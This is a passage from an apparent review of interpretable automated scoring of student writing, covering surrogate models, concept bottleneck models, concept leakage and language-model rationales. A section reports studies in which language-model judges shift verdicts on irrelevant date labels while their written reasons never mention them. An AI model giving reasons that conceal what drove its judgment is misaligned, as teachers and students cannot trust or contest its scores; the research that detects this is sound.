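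Hemenway and Wolfe tried four ways of predicting DeBERTa's scores from the features. Three condensed the features into a few summary scores and then fitted a linear regression. The fourth was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees and can capture thresholds and interactions. They compared the fidelity of all four before making any ranking.

| Input to the surrogate | $R^2$ across the six models | Responses used to calculate $R^2$ |
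|---|---|---|
| Averages for six groups of features chosen in advance | .33–.57 | Same as for fitting |
| Averages for three to ten clusters of correlated features | .26–.55 | Same as for fitting |
| Up to eight factors from a factor analysis | .43–.86 | Same as for fitting |
| All 61 features, in a random forest | .81–.95 | Held out |

The forest had the highest $R^2$ for all six models, although it was given the harder test of responses it had not seen. Checking the fit before ranking features mattered. The six groups chosen in advance are the easiest to explain to a teacher, but ranking them would have described a surrogate that leaves 43 to 67 percent of the variation in DeBERTa's scores unexplained.

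Hemenway and Wolfe point out that the forest's advantage could come from nonlinear effects, from interactions, or from information that the other methods lost by averaging. The comparison therefore doesn't show that DeBERTa's scores depend on the features in a complicated way. A linear regression on all 61 features would have helped separate these possibilities, but it wasn't among the four methods. Averaging may have lost a lot of information. For example, one standard readability formula in the feature set gives easy texts high values, and another gives them low values. The clustering method treats a strong negative correlation as similarity, so it tends to put two such features in the same cluster. Their average is then near zero for every response unless someone reverses one of them.

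Even the forest left 5 to 19 percent of the variance in DeBERTa's scores unexplained, so its typical error was 0.22 to 0.44 standard deviations of those scores. That is small enough for describing general tendencies, but it could matter for a student near the boundary between two marks.

The forest is also hard to read, because it has 100 trees and each can apply up to ten yes-or-no tests in a row before it reaches a prediction. According to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), surrogates commonly become more complex and less readable as their fidelity improves. Hemenway and Wolfe therefore needed SHAP to explain the surrogate, and defined a feature's importance as its average absolute SHAP value over the held-out responses. The resulting ranking is two steps away from DeBERTa, since SHAP explains the forest and the forest only approximates DeBERTa.

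Each step can introduce errors. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) warns that different types of surrogate can be equally accurate yet rely on quite different features. Only one type of surrogate reached high fidelity in this study, and it was trained on one random split of the data. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) checks stability separately from fidelity by refitting the surrogate on resampled data. Hemenway and Wolfe recommend similar checks for future work.

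The composite features cause another problem. "Evidence strength" is partly calculated from "response completeness", so SHAP can split the credit for their shared information between them. SHAP as applied in the study can also pair one student's completeness with another's evidence strength, a combination that no text could produce.

### What the rankings showed

The most important feature in all six rankings was "cohesion strength". "Response completeness" was also consistently near the top. The two traits' top-20 lists shared 17 features for the first prompt, 15 for the second and 18 for the third. Two random lists of 20 from 61 features would share between six and seven on average.

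The models differed more in how they weighted the features they shared. Features for precise vocabulary, "analytical sophistication" and "expressive range" mattered more for Expression, while clause length, readability and control of syntax mattered more for Conventions. Hemenway and Wolfe don't consider the overlap a problem in itself, because a well-developed response is often longer, more cohesive and better constructed.

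Their result looks like the opposite of Kumar and Boulanger's nearly separate lists, perhaps because the studies treated correlated features differently. Kumar and Boulanger removed one feature from each strongly correlated pair, whereas Hemenway and Wolfe kept correlated features and added composites that overlap by construction, so a few broad qualities could occupy many places on both lists. Most single features in the older study also had little effect on accuracy (the top feature for Ideas was worth about 2 percentage points), so many of the places may be due to chance. The two studies therefore don't settle whether models for different criteria usually rely on different qualities of writing.

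### What the names promise and what the formulas measure

The formula for "cohesion strength" combines the number of sentences in a response with the overlap in vocabulary between neighboring sentences, although the name suggests a judgment of whether the ideas belong together. To measure the overlap, the software reduces words to their dictionary forms, counts those that two neighboring sentences share, and divides by the number of different words in the two sentences together.

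Responses A and B each have three sentences. By a hand count, the first and second sentences of Response A share no words, and the second and third share "late" (from "late" and "later"), which is one of 17 different words. The average overlap is (0 + 1/17)/2, or about 0.03. In Response B, the first and second sentences share "school", one of 12 different words, and the second and third share none, so the average is (1/12 + 0)/2, or about 0.04. Response B would therefore get the higher cohesion strength, despite its irrelevant fact about lunches.

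"Response completeness" promises even more. A rater would want to know whether the student had answered every part of the task. The feature only counts sentences:

$$\text{completeness} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of sentences}}{5},\ 1\right)$$

Response A earned full marks but gets 0.6 for completeness. Any response of five or more sentences gets 1.0, whatever it is about. A student can therefore raise the completeness score by adding three full stops in suitable places, without adding any words.

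Several other features have the same problem. The measure of sophisticated vocabulary counts any word longer than eight letters, including "therefore". The variable for average word frequency is calculated from word length and uses no data on how common the words are. "Word-form consistency" is the share of words that are identical to their dictionary forms, so correct plurals and past tenses lower it. Hemenway and Wolfe describe these measures as proxies. They also warn that the importance of a composite such as "analytical sophistication" doesn't mean that DeBERTa represents that quality internally, but readers who see only the ranking will have only the feature names to go by.

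If the ranking listed each feature's formula instead of its name, the main finding would be that DeBERTa's scores for both traits are associated with having several sentences and repeating words from one sentence to the next. This finding is useful, but it supports a much weaker claim about organization than the name "cohesion strength" suggests.

### Matching important features to the rubric

Hemenway and Wolfe also calculated how much of the feature importance falls on qualities that the rubric mentions. Before the calculation, one researcher listed the features that could represent each part of the rubric. For Expression, the parts were analysis, development and evidence, organization, and style. For Conventions, they were grammar and mechanics, consistent usage, and control of complexity. The alignment score is

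$$A = \frac{\sum_{j \in M} I_j}{\sum_{j \in T} I_j}$$

Here $T$ is the set of a model's 15 most important features, $M$ is the subset of $T$ on the researcher's list for that trait, and $I_j$ is the importance of feature $j$.

An invented example with five features shows how much depends on the list:

| Feature | Importance | On the Expression list | On the Conventions list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion strength | 0.20 | Yes | No |
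| Response completeness | 0.10 | Yes | No |
| Lexical precision | 0.08 | Yes | No |
| Average clause length | 0.07 | No | No |
| Verb-tense consistency | 0.05 | No | Yes |

The importances add up to 0.50. If an Expression model had this profile, its alignment would be 0.38/0.50 = 76 percent. A Conventions model with the same profile would get 0.05/0.50 = 10 percent. If the researcher decided that clause length is a sign of controlled syntax and added it to the Conventions list, that alignment would rise to 24 percent without any change in the model.

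The actual alignment was 90 to 95 percent for Expression and 12 to 18 percent for Conventions. The models for the two traits shared most of their top features, so much of this gap probably arises because the same features count as aligned for one trait and unaligned for the other. The low figure for Conventions is still meaningful, because it is odd for scores of grammar and punctuation to be associated mainly with repeated vocabulary and the number of sentences.

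Hemenway and Wolfe offer three explanations, which their data can't separate:

- The features may represent grammar and mechanics too poorly for the surrogate to pick up what DeBERTa responds to.
- The researcher's list may omit features that do reflect the rubric for Conventions.
- DeBERTa's Conventions scores may really depend on broad qualities such as length and cohesion.

The first explanation is plausible because the grammar check covers only some patterns of subject–verb agreement, the punctuation check covers things like missing spaces, and none of the mechanics measures described checks spelling. If DeBERTa lowered a score for every misspelled word, the forest could not directly copy this.

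Yet the forests for Conventions reproduced at least 81 percent of the variance in DeBERTa's scores. If misspellings account for much of that variance, other features must be predicting the misspellings. This is quite possible, since students who write longer and more cohesive responses may also make fewer errors, and the forest could use cohesion as a substitute for the missing spelling count. Fiacco and colleagues note that the effects of correlated features can't be told apart without interventions. One intervention could be to add misspellings to a response, without otherwise changing its sentences or their order, and run DeBERTa again.

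Researchers could also fit a second surrogate to the raters' own scores. *Divergent Preferences Between Human Raters and Large Language Models* used 16 features to compare how raters and the language model Qwen scored 505 English essays by Chinese high school students. Their overall scores agreed well, but Qwen gave more weight to grammatical accuracy and to sophisticated words and syntax, while the raters tolerated minor errors and put more emphasis on content and visual presentation. A similar comparison for Conventions might show that the raters, too, gave higher marks to longer and more cohesive responses, in which case DeBERTa could have learned this pattern from their scores.

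The high figure for Expression, 90 to 95 percent, is also weak evidence, because the list came from a single researcher and nobody checked it independently. Hemenway and Wolfe also say that they designed several of the composite features with the rubric in mind. If a researcher builds a feature to represent development, names it for development and later lists it under development, its importance will count as alignment whether or not the formula captures development.

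The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what a poor model would score. If the Expression list covered 45 of the 61 features, for example, a surrogate that assigned importance at random would average 74 percent. Because the score weights features by importance, a few strong features can produce a high total even when those for other parts of the rubric have almost no importance. "Cohesion strength" was the strongest feature in every model, and Hemenway and Wolfe count it toward Expression. A model that gave Response B extra credit for repeating the word "school" could therefore increase its alignment with the rubric.

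## Models that score each criterion before the total

Hemenway and Wolfe had to decide after training which measured features belonged to which part of the rubric, and much of their result depended on that decision. A developer can instead build the criteria into the scoring model, so that it must score each one before producing a total. The criterion scores are then part of the model's computation, whereas a surrogate model only approximates that computation.

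### Two steps and a teacher's correction

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. An encoder reads the input and predicts scores for a short list of named qualities, called concepts, and a head computes the final output from these scores alone. Much of the research uses images. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gives the example of identifying a bird's species from concepts such as black wings. In scoring, the concepts are rubric criteria. For a response $x$ and $K$ criteria,

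$$\hat{c} = (\hat{c}_1, \dots, \hat{c}_K) = g(x), \qquad \hat{s} = h(\hat{c})$$

The encoder $g$ is usually a fine-tuned language model, and the head $h$ can be as simple as a weighted sum. Since $x$ doesn't appear in the second formula, the text can affect the total only through the criterion scores.

The rubric for the school-day question gives one point each for a claim, a relevant fact and reasoning, so $h$ adds the three scores. If the encoder gives Response A (1, 1, 1), the total is 3. Suppose it correctly gives Response B no point for the fact about lunches but wrongly gives a reasoning point because of the word "therefore". The scores are then (1, 0, 1), and the total is 2, one point too many. A teacher who saw only the total could overrule it, but she wouldn't know which criterion was scored wrongly. With the separate scores, she can see the undeserved reasoning point and change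 it to 0. The head then returns 1 without processing the text again. Researchers call such a correction an intervention.

Training requires criterion scores as well as totals. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to use them. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the raters' criterion scores, and the head separately learns to turn the raters' criterion scores into totals. In sequential training, the head learns from the finished encoder's predictions instead. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimize

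$$\lambda\,L_c\bigl(g(x), c\bigr) + L_s\bigl(h(g(x)), s\bigr)$$

where $L_c$ measures errors in the criterion scores, $L_s$ measures errors in the total, and $\lambda$ sets how much the criterion errors count. If $\lambda$ is 0, nothing connects the number called "relevant fact" with facts.

### EssayCBM and its successor

In *EssayCBM*, Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied this design to argumentative essays. Their eight concepts are thesis clarity, evidence use, organization and coherence, grammar, vocabulary, sentence variety, critical thinking and fluency. They trained the encoder and head jointly and compared four versions with unconstrained models that predict the grade directly. Macro-F1 in the table averages the F1 for each grade, so rare grades count as much as common ones.

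| Encoder | Accuracy (%), unconstrained | Accuracy (%), EssayCBM | Macro-F1 (%), unconstrained | Macro-F1 (%), EssayCBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.70 | 81.14 | 60.0 | 62.4 |
| RoBERTa | 80.70 | 79.39 | 62.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-2 | 78.07 | 79.03 | 57.8 | 56.2 |
| LSTM | 79.39 | 80.19 | 44.3 | 44.2 |

The bottleneck does not seem to reduce accuracy much, although the comparison may be coarse. Six of the eight accuracies correspond to whole numbers of essays out of 228. If the test set was that size, BERT's gain amounts to one more essay scored correctly.

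Chaudhary and colleagues did not compare the eight criterion scores with instructors' scores, and they leave that comparison to future work. The encoder learned from labels that the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash generated and the researchers checked for consistency. A perfect encoder would therefore reproduce Gemini's rating of an essay's evidence.

*REC-CBM* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping team, does evaluate the criterion scores. It uses three public datasets: Mohler (short answers), ASAP 2.0 (essays) and MOCHA (reading comprehension). None came with criterion scores, so three experts wrote rubrics, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro applied them, and the experts reviewed the results and settled inconsistent cases. With RoBERTa as the encoder, the model matched these labels on 74, 64 and 76 percent of criterion scores respectively. ASAP 2.0 has eight criteria,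 so about three scores per essay differed from the labels. The model still predicted the final grade slightly better than the unconstrained RoBERTa on all three datasets, with 64.2 percent accuracy against 62.0 on ASAP 2.0, for example. With T5 as the encoder, however, the unconstrained model did better on Mohler.

Zhao and colleagues also simulated teachers' corrections by replacing the model's most confident criterion scores with correct, wrong or random ones. Wrong and random scores lowered grade accuracy by 30 to 45 points when the researchers replaced the most scores, while correct ones left it the same or slightly better. The researchers take this asymmetry as a sign of faithfulness. The drop confirms that the grade depends on the criterion scores, but the architecture already guarantees some dependence. It is more surprising that correct scores helped so little when a quarter or more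 of the predictions were wrong. The model's most confident predictions may have been right already, in which case replacing the least confident ones would have been a better test of what a teacher can achieve. The researchers also point out that the head had learned from predicted scores, which are less clear-cut than the correct labels.

### AnalyticScore

Other designs keep the two steps but obtain the intermediate scores from a prompted language model. Kim, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Design of Interpretable Automated Scoring for Large-Scale Educational Assessments*, an earlier version of "Interpretability from the Ground Up", derive four principles from what test takers, developers and score users need:

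- *Faithfulness*, in the sense defined earlier.
- *Groundedness:* the model's initial features are elements of the student's work that a person can understand and identify.
- *Traceability:* the model consists of well-defined steps with specified inputs.
- *Interchangeability:* a person could carry out any of these steps and substitute the result.

Even faithful heatmaps fall short of these standards, because nobody can use a heatmap to carry out a scoring step in the model's place.

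AnalyticScore scores short answers in three phases. First, GPT-4.1 lists 15 short statements that are common in a large sample of student responses and help to tell the responses apart. A language model then compares each new response with every statement and labels it 2 for a direct paraphrase, 1 for a partial one and 0 for none. Finally, an ordinal logistic regression adds up a learned weight for each label and compares the sum with learned thresholds to choose the score. Only this phase uses the raters' scores.

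With invented weights, the statement "school should start at nine" might be worth 1.0, "teenagers' body clocks make them fall asleep late" 1.5, and "a later start gives students more sleep" 0.5. The thresholds for 1, 2 and 3 points might be 0.4, 1.8 and 2.7. Response A collects 3.0 and gets a 3, while Response B collects 1.5 and gets a 1. Both totals are right, and a reader can follow every step. But Response B earns the same 0.5 as Response A for its last sentence, although nothing in B supports that sentence. These features record what a student stated but not whether one statement supports another. A student also gets nothing for a relevant but unusual fact, because it isn't on the list.

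On ten questions from ASAP-SAS, a collection of students' short answers, AnalyticScore with GPT-4.1-mini reached an average QWK of .72. The best unconstrained model reached .78, and two human raters reached .88. The gap between AnalyticScore and the best unconstrained models was wider on the reading questions about literature, where AnalyticScore reached .60 and the unconstrained models .69.

Kim and colleagues had no human criterion scores for comparison, so they asked seven people to label paraphrases in 50 pairs of a response and a statement for each of three subject areas. A small Llama model, trained on another model's labels, agreed with the majority label at QWK values of about .90 for science, .72 for informational texts and .81 for literature. For science and literature, this agreement was closer than that of the system's total scores. The model did much worse on the partial paraphrase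 label, with an F1 of no more than .26 in any area.

The seven people took between two and a half and three and a half hours for 150 pairs, or at least a minute per pair. At that rate, checking all 15 statements for one response would take at least 15 minutes, so interchangeability is more realistic for disputed scores than for routine marking.

### Pearson's subtraits

*Toward Subtrait-Level Model Explainability in Automated Writing Evaluation* (Andrade-Lotero, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt by Pearson researchers to have a language model score the parts of a trait directly. The trait "purpose and organization" has four subtraits, including the introduction and the conclusion, and "evidence and elaboration" has another four. Four experts scored 225 middle school responses, each read twice, and highlighted the passages that supported their decisions. GPT-4o mini received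 the rubric for one subtrait at a time and had to return a score from 0 to 3 and a passage from the response. The table gives agreement as QWK.

| Subtrait | Two human raters | Model and human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Concluding statement | .675 | .325 |
| Introduction of the topic | .673 | .291 |
| Facts and quotations | .582 | .489 |
| Explanation of main points | .559 | .282 |
| Paragraph organization | .518 | .368 |
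| Cohesion and transitions | .494 | .333 |
| Formal style | .464 | .333 |
| Domain-specific vocabulary | .384 | .342 |

The model fell furthest behind on introductions and conclusions, where the raters agreed most. It also rarely gave extreme scores, and gave a 0 to only 14 percent of the responses that deserved one for their conclusion.

The extracted passages show a similar weakness. For a response without a conclusion, the human rater highlighted nothing, as expected when the criterion concerns an omission, but the model returned every paragraph. For transitions, the rater marked single words such as "gradually" and "unlike", while the model returned the whole sentences. The rater and the model had agreed on the score in both examples, so agreement on a criterion score doesn't imply agreement on the evidence for it.

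The study did not compute trait scores from the model's subtrait scores, so it reports no agreement figure for a total. The human raters' average subtrait scores correlated with their trait scores at .72 and .77, but the same people gave both.

### Subtrait scores in a regression

Bruno and Becker (2025), also at Pearson, supplied the missing step from subtraits to a total in *Explainable Writing Scores via Fine-grained, LLM-Generated Features*. They used stories that eighth graders had written for six state test prompts. They took five subtraits from a national curriculum standard for narrative writing: context, narrative techniques, transitions, descriptive language and conclusion. Three language models scored each story on each subtrait, and a linear regression combined the five scores into a total. The researchers required every weight to be zero or positive so that a better subtrait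 score could never lower the total.

Subtrait scores from GPT-4o mini gave an average QWK of .81 with the human totals. Llama 3.1 8B reached .78 and Gemma 7B .59, compared with .89 to .93 for the models Pearson used in practice. Using five readable scores from GPT-4o mini thus gave a QWK within about .10 of that of a far more complex model. However, the responses were spread fairly evenly over the marks, and QWK tends to be higher in such a sample than when most marks lie in the middle.

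Bruno and Becker consider the readable weights the main benefit. GPT-4o mini's regression put an average of 34 percent of its weight on narrative techniques and 8 percent on descriptive language. Gemma's put 47 percent on descriptive language and 1 percent on the conclusion, which they consider a reason to reject Gemma. A writing expert could spot this without knowing machine learning. But if a model passes this check, its weights only show that the regression relies on scores labeled with sensible criteria. The regressions for GPT-4o mini and Llama performed about equally well, yet GPT-4o mini's gave transitions 17 percent of the weight and Llama's gave them 30 percent. This difference can't come from the students' stories or the raters, which were almost the same in both cases.

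The study had no human subtrait scores, so the accuracy of the model's five subtrait scores is unknown. The earlier Pearson study gives reason to doubt them, because the same model, GPT-4o mini, agreed only weakly with raters on individual subtraits, though the genre and subtraits were different. Inaccurate subtrait scores could still predict the total well if each were a noisy impression of the story's overall quality. Averaging the five would then cancel much of the noise, even though none of them measured the quality it is named after.

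### The step that stays opaque

Chaudhary and colleagues call their concept-to-grade mapping "transparent and traceable", which fairly describes the step from criteria to total, since anyone can check that 1 + 0 + 1 is 2. The description doesn't fit the step from text to criterion. The encoder is a neural network with many layers, and everything in earlier sections about such networks also applies to its criterion scores. When it gave Response B a point for reasoning, it may have misjudged the argument or merely detected the word "therefore", and the displayed 1 looks the same in both cases.

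The REC-CBM encoder has separate attention weights for each criterion. Its developers display these weights over the text and describe the resulting representations as directly interpretable. But attention weights are not attributions, as explained earlier, and even an accurate attribution would leave open whether highlighted words can express a criterion. Finding out what the encoder has learned would require testing its internal representation of the criterion, which a later section discusses.

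The bottleneck still helps a teacher check the model, because it's easier to tell whether a response contains a relevant fact than whether it deserves a score of 2. With interchangeability, she can also judge each criterion herself and compare her results with the model's, even though she can't read its computation.

That depends on the total being computed from the criterion scores alone. In *AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, one language model call extracts components from the response, such as whether it draws a valid conclusion, and a second call assigns the score. The extraction was fairly accurate on a science question, where it agreed with human annotators about valid conclusions in 90 percent of cases. Using two calls also usually improved agreement with raters compared with scoring in one call. But the second call also receives the original response and may use it to overrule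 the extracted components, so a teacher who corrects a component can't be sure that the score will change accordingly.

### Concept leakage

A strict bottleneck can have a hidden route as well. Encoders often output criterion scores with decimals, which can hold more information than a teacher reads from them. Suppose that half of the responses to the school-day question are like A and deserve a 3, and half are like B and deserve a 1. All of them make a claim. The encoder gives the claim criterion 0.95 for responses like A and 0.70 for responses like B. Rounded, both are 1, so the criterion score is right every time. But a head that computes

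$$\hat{s} = 1 + 8\,(\hat{c}_1 - 0.70)$$

gets every total right from the claim score alone, without using the scores for fact and reasoning at all.

A teacher checks Response B, agrees that it makes a claim, and sets that score to exactly 1. The head returns 3.4, and B's total rises from 1 to 3, although she only confirmed what the display already showed. If she lowered the reasoning score instead, the total would not change. Parisini and colleagues describe the same danger in medicine, where a model's score for tumor grade could contain hidden information about whether metastases are present. A doctor who corrected the grade would then change the treatment recommendation for reasons unrelated to the correction.

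They define leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity tells us about another. Let $C_i$ be the true score on criterion $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the predicted one and $Y$ the total. There is leakage from the total if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

In the example, the true claim score is always 1, so it gives no information about the total and the right side is 0 bits. The predicted score shows which of two equally common totals is correct, so the left side is 1 bit. Leakage between criteria has the same form, with another criterion's true score in place of $Y$.

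Real criterion scores take many values, so researchers can only estimate these quantities. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their estimates depended on the choice of classifier, and rigorously tested their measure only on synthetic data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a more direct test. It trains one simple classifier on the true values of the few concepts least relevant to the label, and another on their predicted values. If the predicted values give better results, they must contain extra information about the label. In essay scoring, one could test whether the model's grammar scores predict the content mark better than the raters' grammar scores do.

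A model can have a low leakage score without a working bottleneck. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed both kinds of leakage for four types of image model. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 for leakage from the label and 0.012 for leakage between concepts. Another type scored almost zero on both, but only because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts. Researchers therefore need to combine leakage measures with interventions, which show whether the output depends on the concept scores.

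The remedies correspond to the causes that Parisini and colleagues identify:

- *Scores that can hold too much.* The developer can train the two parts independently and round the criterion scores before the head receives them. In the example, both claim scores become 1 and the hidden signal disappears.
- *Too little weight on the criteria.* In joint training, a larger $\lambda$ makes it more costly to distort a criterion score for the sake of the total.
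- *An unsuitable head.* If the rubric gives points only for a fact and a link together, a head that can only add will make errors. Joint training can reduce these by lowering the fact's score whenever the link is missing. A head that can represent the rule removes this incentive.
- *Missing criteria.* If raters reward something that isn't on the list, the encoder can lower its error by hiding that quality in another score.

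EssayCBM uses joint training, so it is open to this problem, and it reports no leakage test. REC-CBM trains and freezes its encoder before fitting the head, so errors in the total cannot distort the criterion scores. However, the unrounded scores can still carry extra information.

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to the aim of removing all leakage. He argues that some leakage is benign, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a strict bottleneck then loses accuracy. He proposes training the model to predict well when someone has replaced every concept score with its true value. Leaked information can then improve predictions when nobody corrects the scores, without making corrections unreliable. For the school-day question, such training would force the head to return 1 for (1, 0, 0).

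How far this argument applies to scoring depends on where the total comes from. If the rubric defines the total as the sum of the criterion points, the list of criteria is complete by definition and leakage has no legitimate use. If raters gave one holistic mark, as they did for the stories that Bruno and Becker used, they may have rewarded qualities that no list contains, so the argument is stronger. Even then, a student appealing a mark can't contest a reason that the criterion scores don't show.

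### Criteria on which raters disagree

Among the eight subtraits in the first Pearson study, the raters agreed least on domain-specific vocabulary, with a QWK of .384. The model's .342 was close to that, but this is weak evidence of near-human performance because the raters themselves hardly agreed. A model can also agree with a rater more closely than two raters agree with each other, as in Uto's analysis of holistic scores. If the raters' errors are independent and equally large, a model that predicted the true score exactly would correlate with either rater at the square root of the correlation between them. Treating QWK as a correlation gives about .62 for vocabulary and .82 for concluding statements, and the model was far below both.

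Some of the disagreement came from the procedure. The raters worked through responses to 45 prompts in mixed order, and their software didn't show the prompt next to the response. Without the prompt, they could hardly judge which vocabulary belonged to the subject, though conclusions are easier to judge out of context. Dividing a trait into parts may also help raters agree. Their agreement was only .338 on "purpose and organization" as a whole, but at least .494 on each of its four subtraits.

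Zhao and colleagues deal with unreliable criteria inside the model. REC-CBM treats each predicted criterion score as a noisy measurement of a true one. If $\tilde{s}$ is the list of predicted scores, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the corrected scores are

$$\mu = (\Omega + D^{-1})^{-1} D^{-1}\,\tilde{s}$$

where $D$ contains the estimated noise of each criterion and $\Omega$ describes how the true scores vary together. The model learns both. Noisy scores shrink toward zero, and related criteria influence each other.

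For two criteria, a claim and a relevant fact, let both noise variances be 1 and let $\Omega$ have 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, so that good claims and relevant facts tend to occur together. Response B has a claim and no relevant fact, so its scores are (1, 0). The formula turns them into about (0.53, 0.13). The head can make up for the general shrinkage with larger weights, but B now gets some credit for a fact because it made a claim. This is statistically reasonable when the 0 comes from an unreliable encoder, since it may be a mistake. It is harder to defend when a teacher has read the response and entered the 0 herself, because the formula treats her entry as one more noisy measurement. A penalty during training discourages such links between criteria unless the data support them, but data from real student writing often do.

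Random rater errors partly cancel out over thousands of training responses, but a halo effect does not. A rater who likes an essay may raise all of its criterion scores, and a language model that generates labels could do the same. The encoder then learns to score "evidence" partly on overall quality. The leakage tests won't detect this, because they compare the predicted scores with labels that already contain the same information about the total. A testing agency could reduce the problem by having a different rater score each criterion of a response, so that no single impression of an essay affects all of its labels.

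## Written reasons and edited responses as explanations

When a scoring model gives Response B no point for a relevant fact, a teacher can see which point is missing but not why. A language model can write a reason, called a rationale, in the rubric's terms, such as "The student cites lunch prices, which have no bearing on when school should start." A rationale can describe how two sentences relate or point out that evidence is missing, which a heatmap can't do. But language models can write fluent reasons for almost any score, so the reason about lunch prices could be true of Response B but unrelated to how the model arrived at a 1.

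### Before the score, after it, or from another model

A language model generates its output one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. The order of rationale and score therefore matters. For a response $x$, a rationale $r$ and a score $s$, the probability of the whole output is one of these products:

$$\text{rationale first: } P(r\mid x)\,P(s\mid x,r) \qquad\qquad \text{score first: } P(s\mid x)\,P(r\mid x,s)$$

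If the model writes the rationale first, it computes the score from a text that includes the rationale, so the rationale can be one of the causes of the score. But that text also includes the response, and the model might give the same score regardless of the rationale. If the model writes the score first, the score's probability is $P(s\mid x)$, which doesn't include the rationale, so the rationale can't have caused the score. It could still describe the cause correctly, since the same network processes the same response, but nothing in the procedure ensures this.

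When a different model writes the rationale, it has only the response and the score to work from. Its rationale is therefore a hypothesis about why the scoring model gave that score, and it needs to be tested.

The wording of a prompt doesn't always show whether the model writes its reasons before its score. *BoRP* (2026) prints a prompt for rating dialogues that lists "formulate a core rationale" as a step before "assign a score", but the required output format puts the score first, so the model produces the score before it writes any reason.

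Do, Ryu and Lee (2025) describe an essay scorer called RaDME in *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the ASAP essays with their human trait scores and asked for one sentence to justify each score. They then trained T5-large, a much smaller model, to output a trait's score followed by a rationale like Llama's. RaDME's average QWK over the traits was .711, compared with .682 when it wrote the rationale first and .664 when it was trained to output scores alone.

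The researchers recommend the score-first order because it is more accurate and, according to GPT-4's ratings, produces better rationales. However, it is less useful for learning what caused a score. The gain from .664 to .711 suggests that learning to write rationales improved the scores in general, but it isn't evidence that the sentence below a particular essay names what lowered that essay's score. Llama wrote its sentences to fit marks that people had given, and it might have justified a wrong mark just as fluently. Researchers could test this by giving Llama wrong marks and seeing whether readers notice.

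Do and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare 1,000 of the small model's rationales with Llama's, and GPT-4o judged 66.7 percent of the small model's to be at least as accurate. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote rationales close in meaning to those of human raters. Both results concern how plausible the rationales are, not how faithfully they reflect the way the models scored.

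### Catching an unfaithful rationale

One way to test a rationale is to alter a detail that shouldn't matter, then check whether the verdict changes and whether the rationale mentions that detail. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to choose the better of two texts and give a short reason. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative writing pieces. The researchers attached invented labels to the texts, for example that one dated from 1950 and the other from 2025, and then swapped the labels.

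On the factual answers, GPT-4o chose a text 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date, but its reasons never mentioned dates. Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points on the creative writing, and its reasons never mentioned dates either. Qwen3 235B mentioned the date in 57 percent of its reasons on the factual answers, but its choices still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning an irrelevant influence didn't remove it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had already found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely acknowledged such labels.

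In grading, the label could be a student's name or school. The evidence only partly applies there, because these models compared two texts instead of applying a rubric, they wrote their reasons after choosing, and newer models have since replaced them. A short reason can't list every small influence, but a 71-point shift is large.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to prevent the problem by having the judge first write notes on each criterion and cite passages from the source. The procedure then locks the notes, and the judge must score the texts from them alone before ranking them. They tested this on summaries with true, false and meaningless labels, and report that the verdicts and explanations were much less sensitive to the labels than when the judge chose directly and gave reasons afterwards.

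One of their measures records how much the wording of the explanation changed, using only cases in which a false label left the verdict unchanged. This is a useful check because the texts hadn't changed either. However, stable explanations aren't necessarily faithful. The crude model that counts "because" and "therefore" ignores labels, so if its rationales were always praise for the relevance of the student's fact, they would be stable but wrong about how the model scores.

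Another advantage of locked notes is that, if the score comes from them alone, they are part of its cause, much as the criterion scores are in a concept bottleneck model. However, the step from the response to the notes remains as opaque as before.

A rationale that precedes the score without any such lock would also suit the test in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026), which rewrites one step of a model's reasoning and counts the step as faithful if the final answer changes. For Response B, one could replace "the fact about lunches is irrelevant" with "the fact about lunches is relevant" and let the model finish. If the score is 1 either way, the sentence had no effect by itself. The test can miss a sentence that mattered if another sentence makes the same point, just as deleting one of two sufficient reasons changed nothing under the rule $h$.

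Another test is to change the input and check whether the new answer fits the explanation. It works whatever the order, and also when a different model wrote the rationale. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a second model reads the explanation of an answer and predicts the first model's answer to a changed question. *Position* (2026) proposes changing exactly the factor that the rationale called decisive. Replacing Response A with Response B, which exposed the crude model earlier, is a test of this kind. For lists without written reasons, a version of this test is to delete the sentences the model listed, as Bueno and colleagues did with classroom transcripts.

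### The rubrics that language models write

A language model can write out the scoring rules for a whole question instead of justifying one score. In *Unveiling Scoring Processes*, Wu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) asked Mixtral to write analytic rubrics for 12 middle school science questions and compared them with rubrics by human experts. They then had Mixtral score 100 responses per question with each kind of rubric. The match in the table is an F1 score that combines the share of Mixtral's rules that resemble a human rule with the share of human rules that Mixtral covered.

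| Rubric in the scoring prompt | Match with the human rubric (F1) | Scoring accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No analytic rubric | – | 34.8 |
| Written by Mixtral after one example rubric | .58 | 49.2 |
| Written by Mixtral after 11 example rubrics | .66 | 49.4 |
| The same, plus graded student responses | .35 | 48.4 |
| The same 11 examples, plus a human holistic rubric | .75 | 54.6 |
| Written by human experts | 1.00 | 50.4 |

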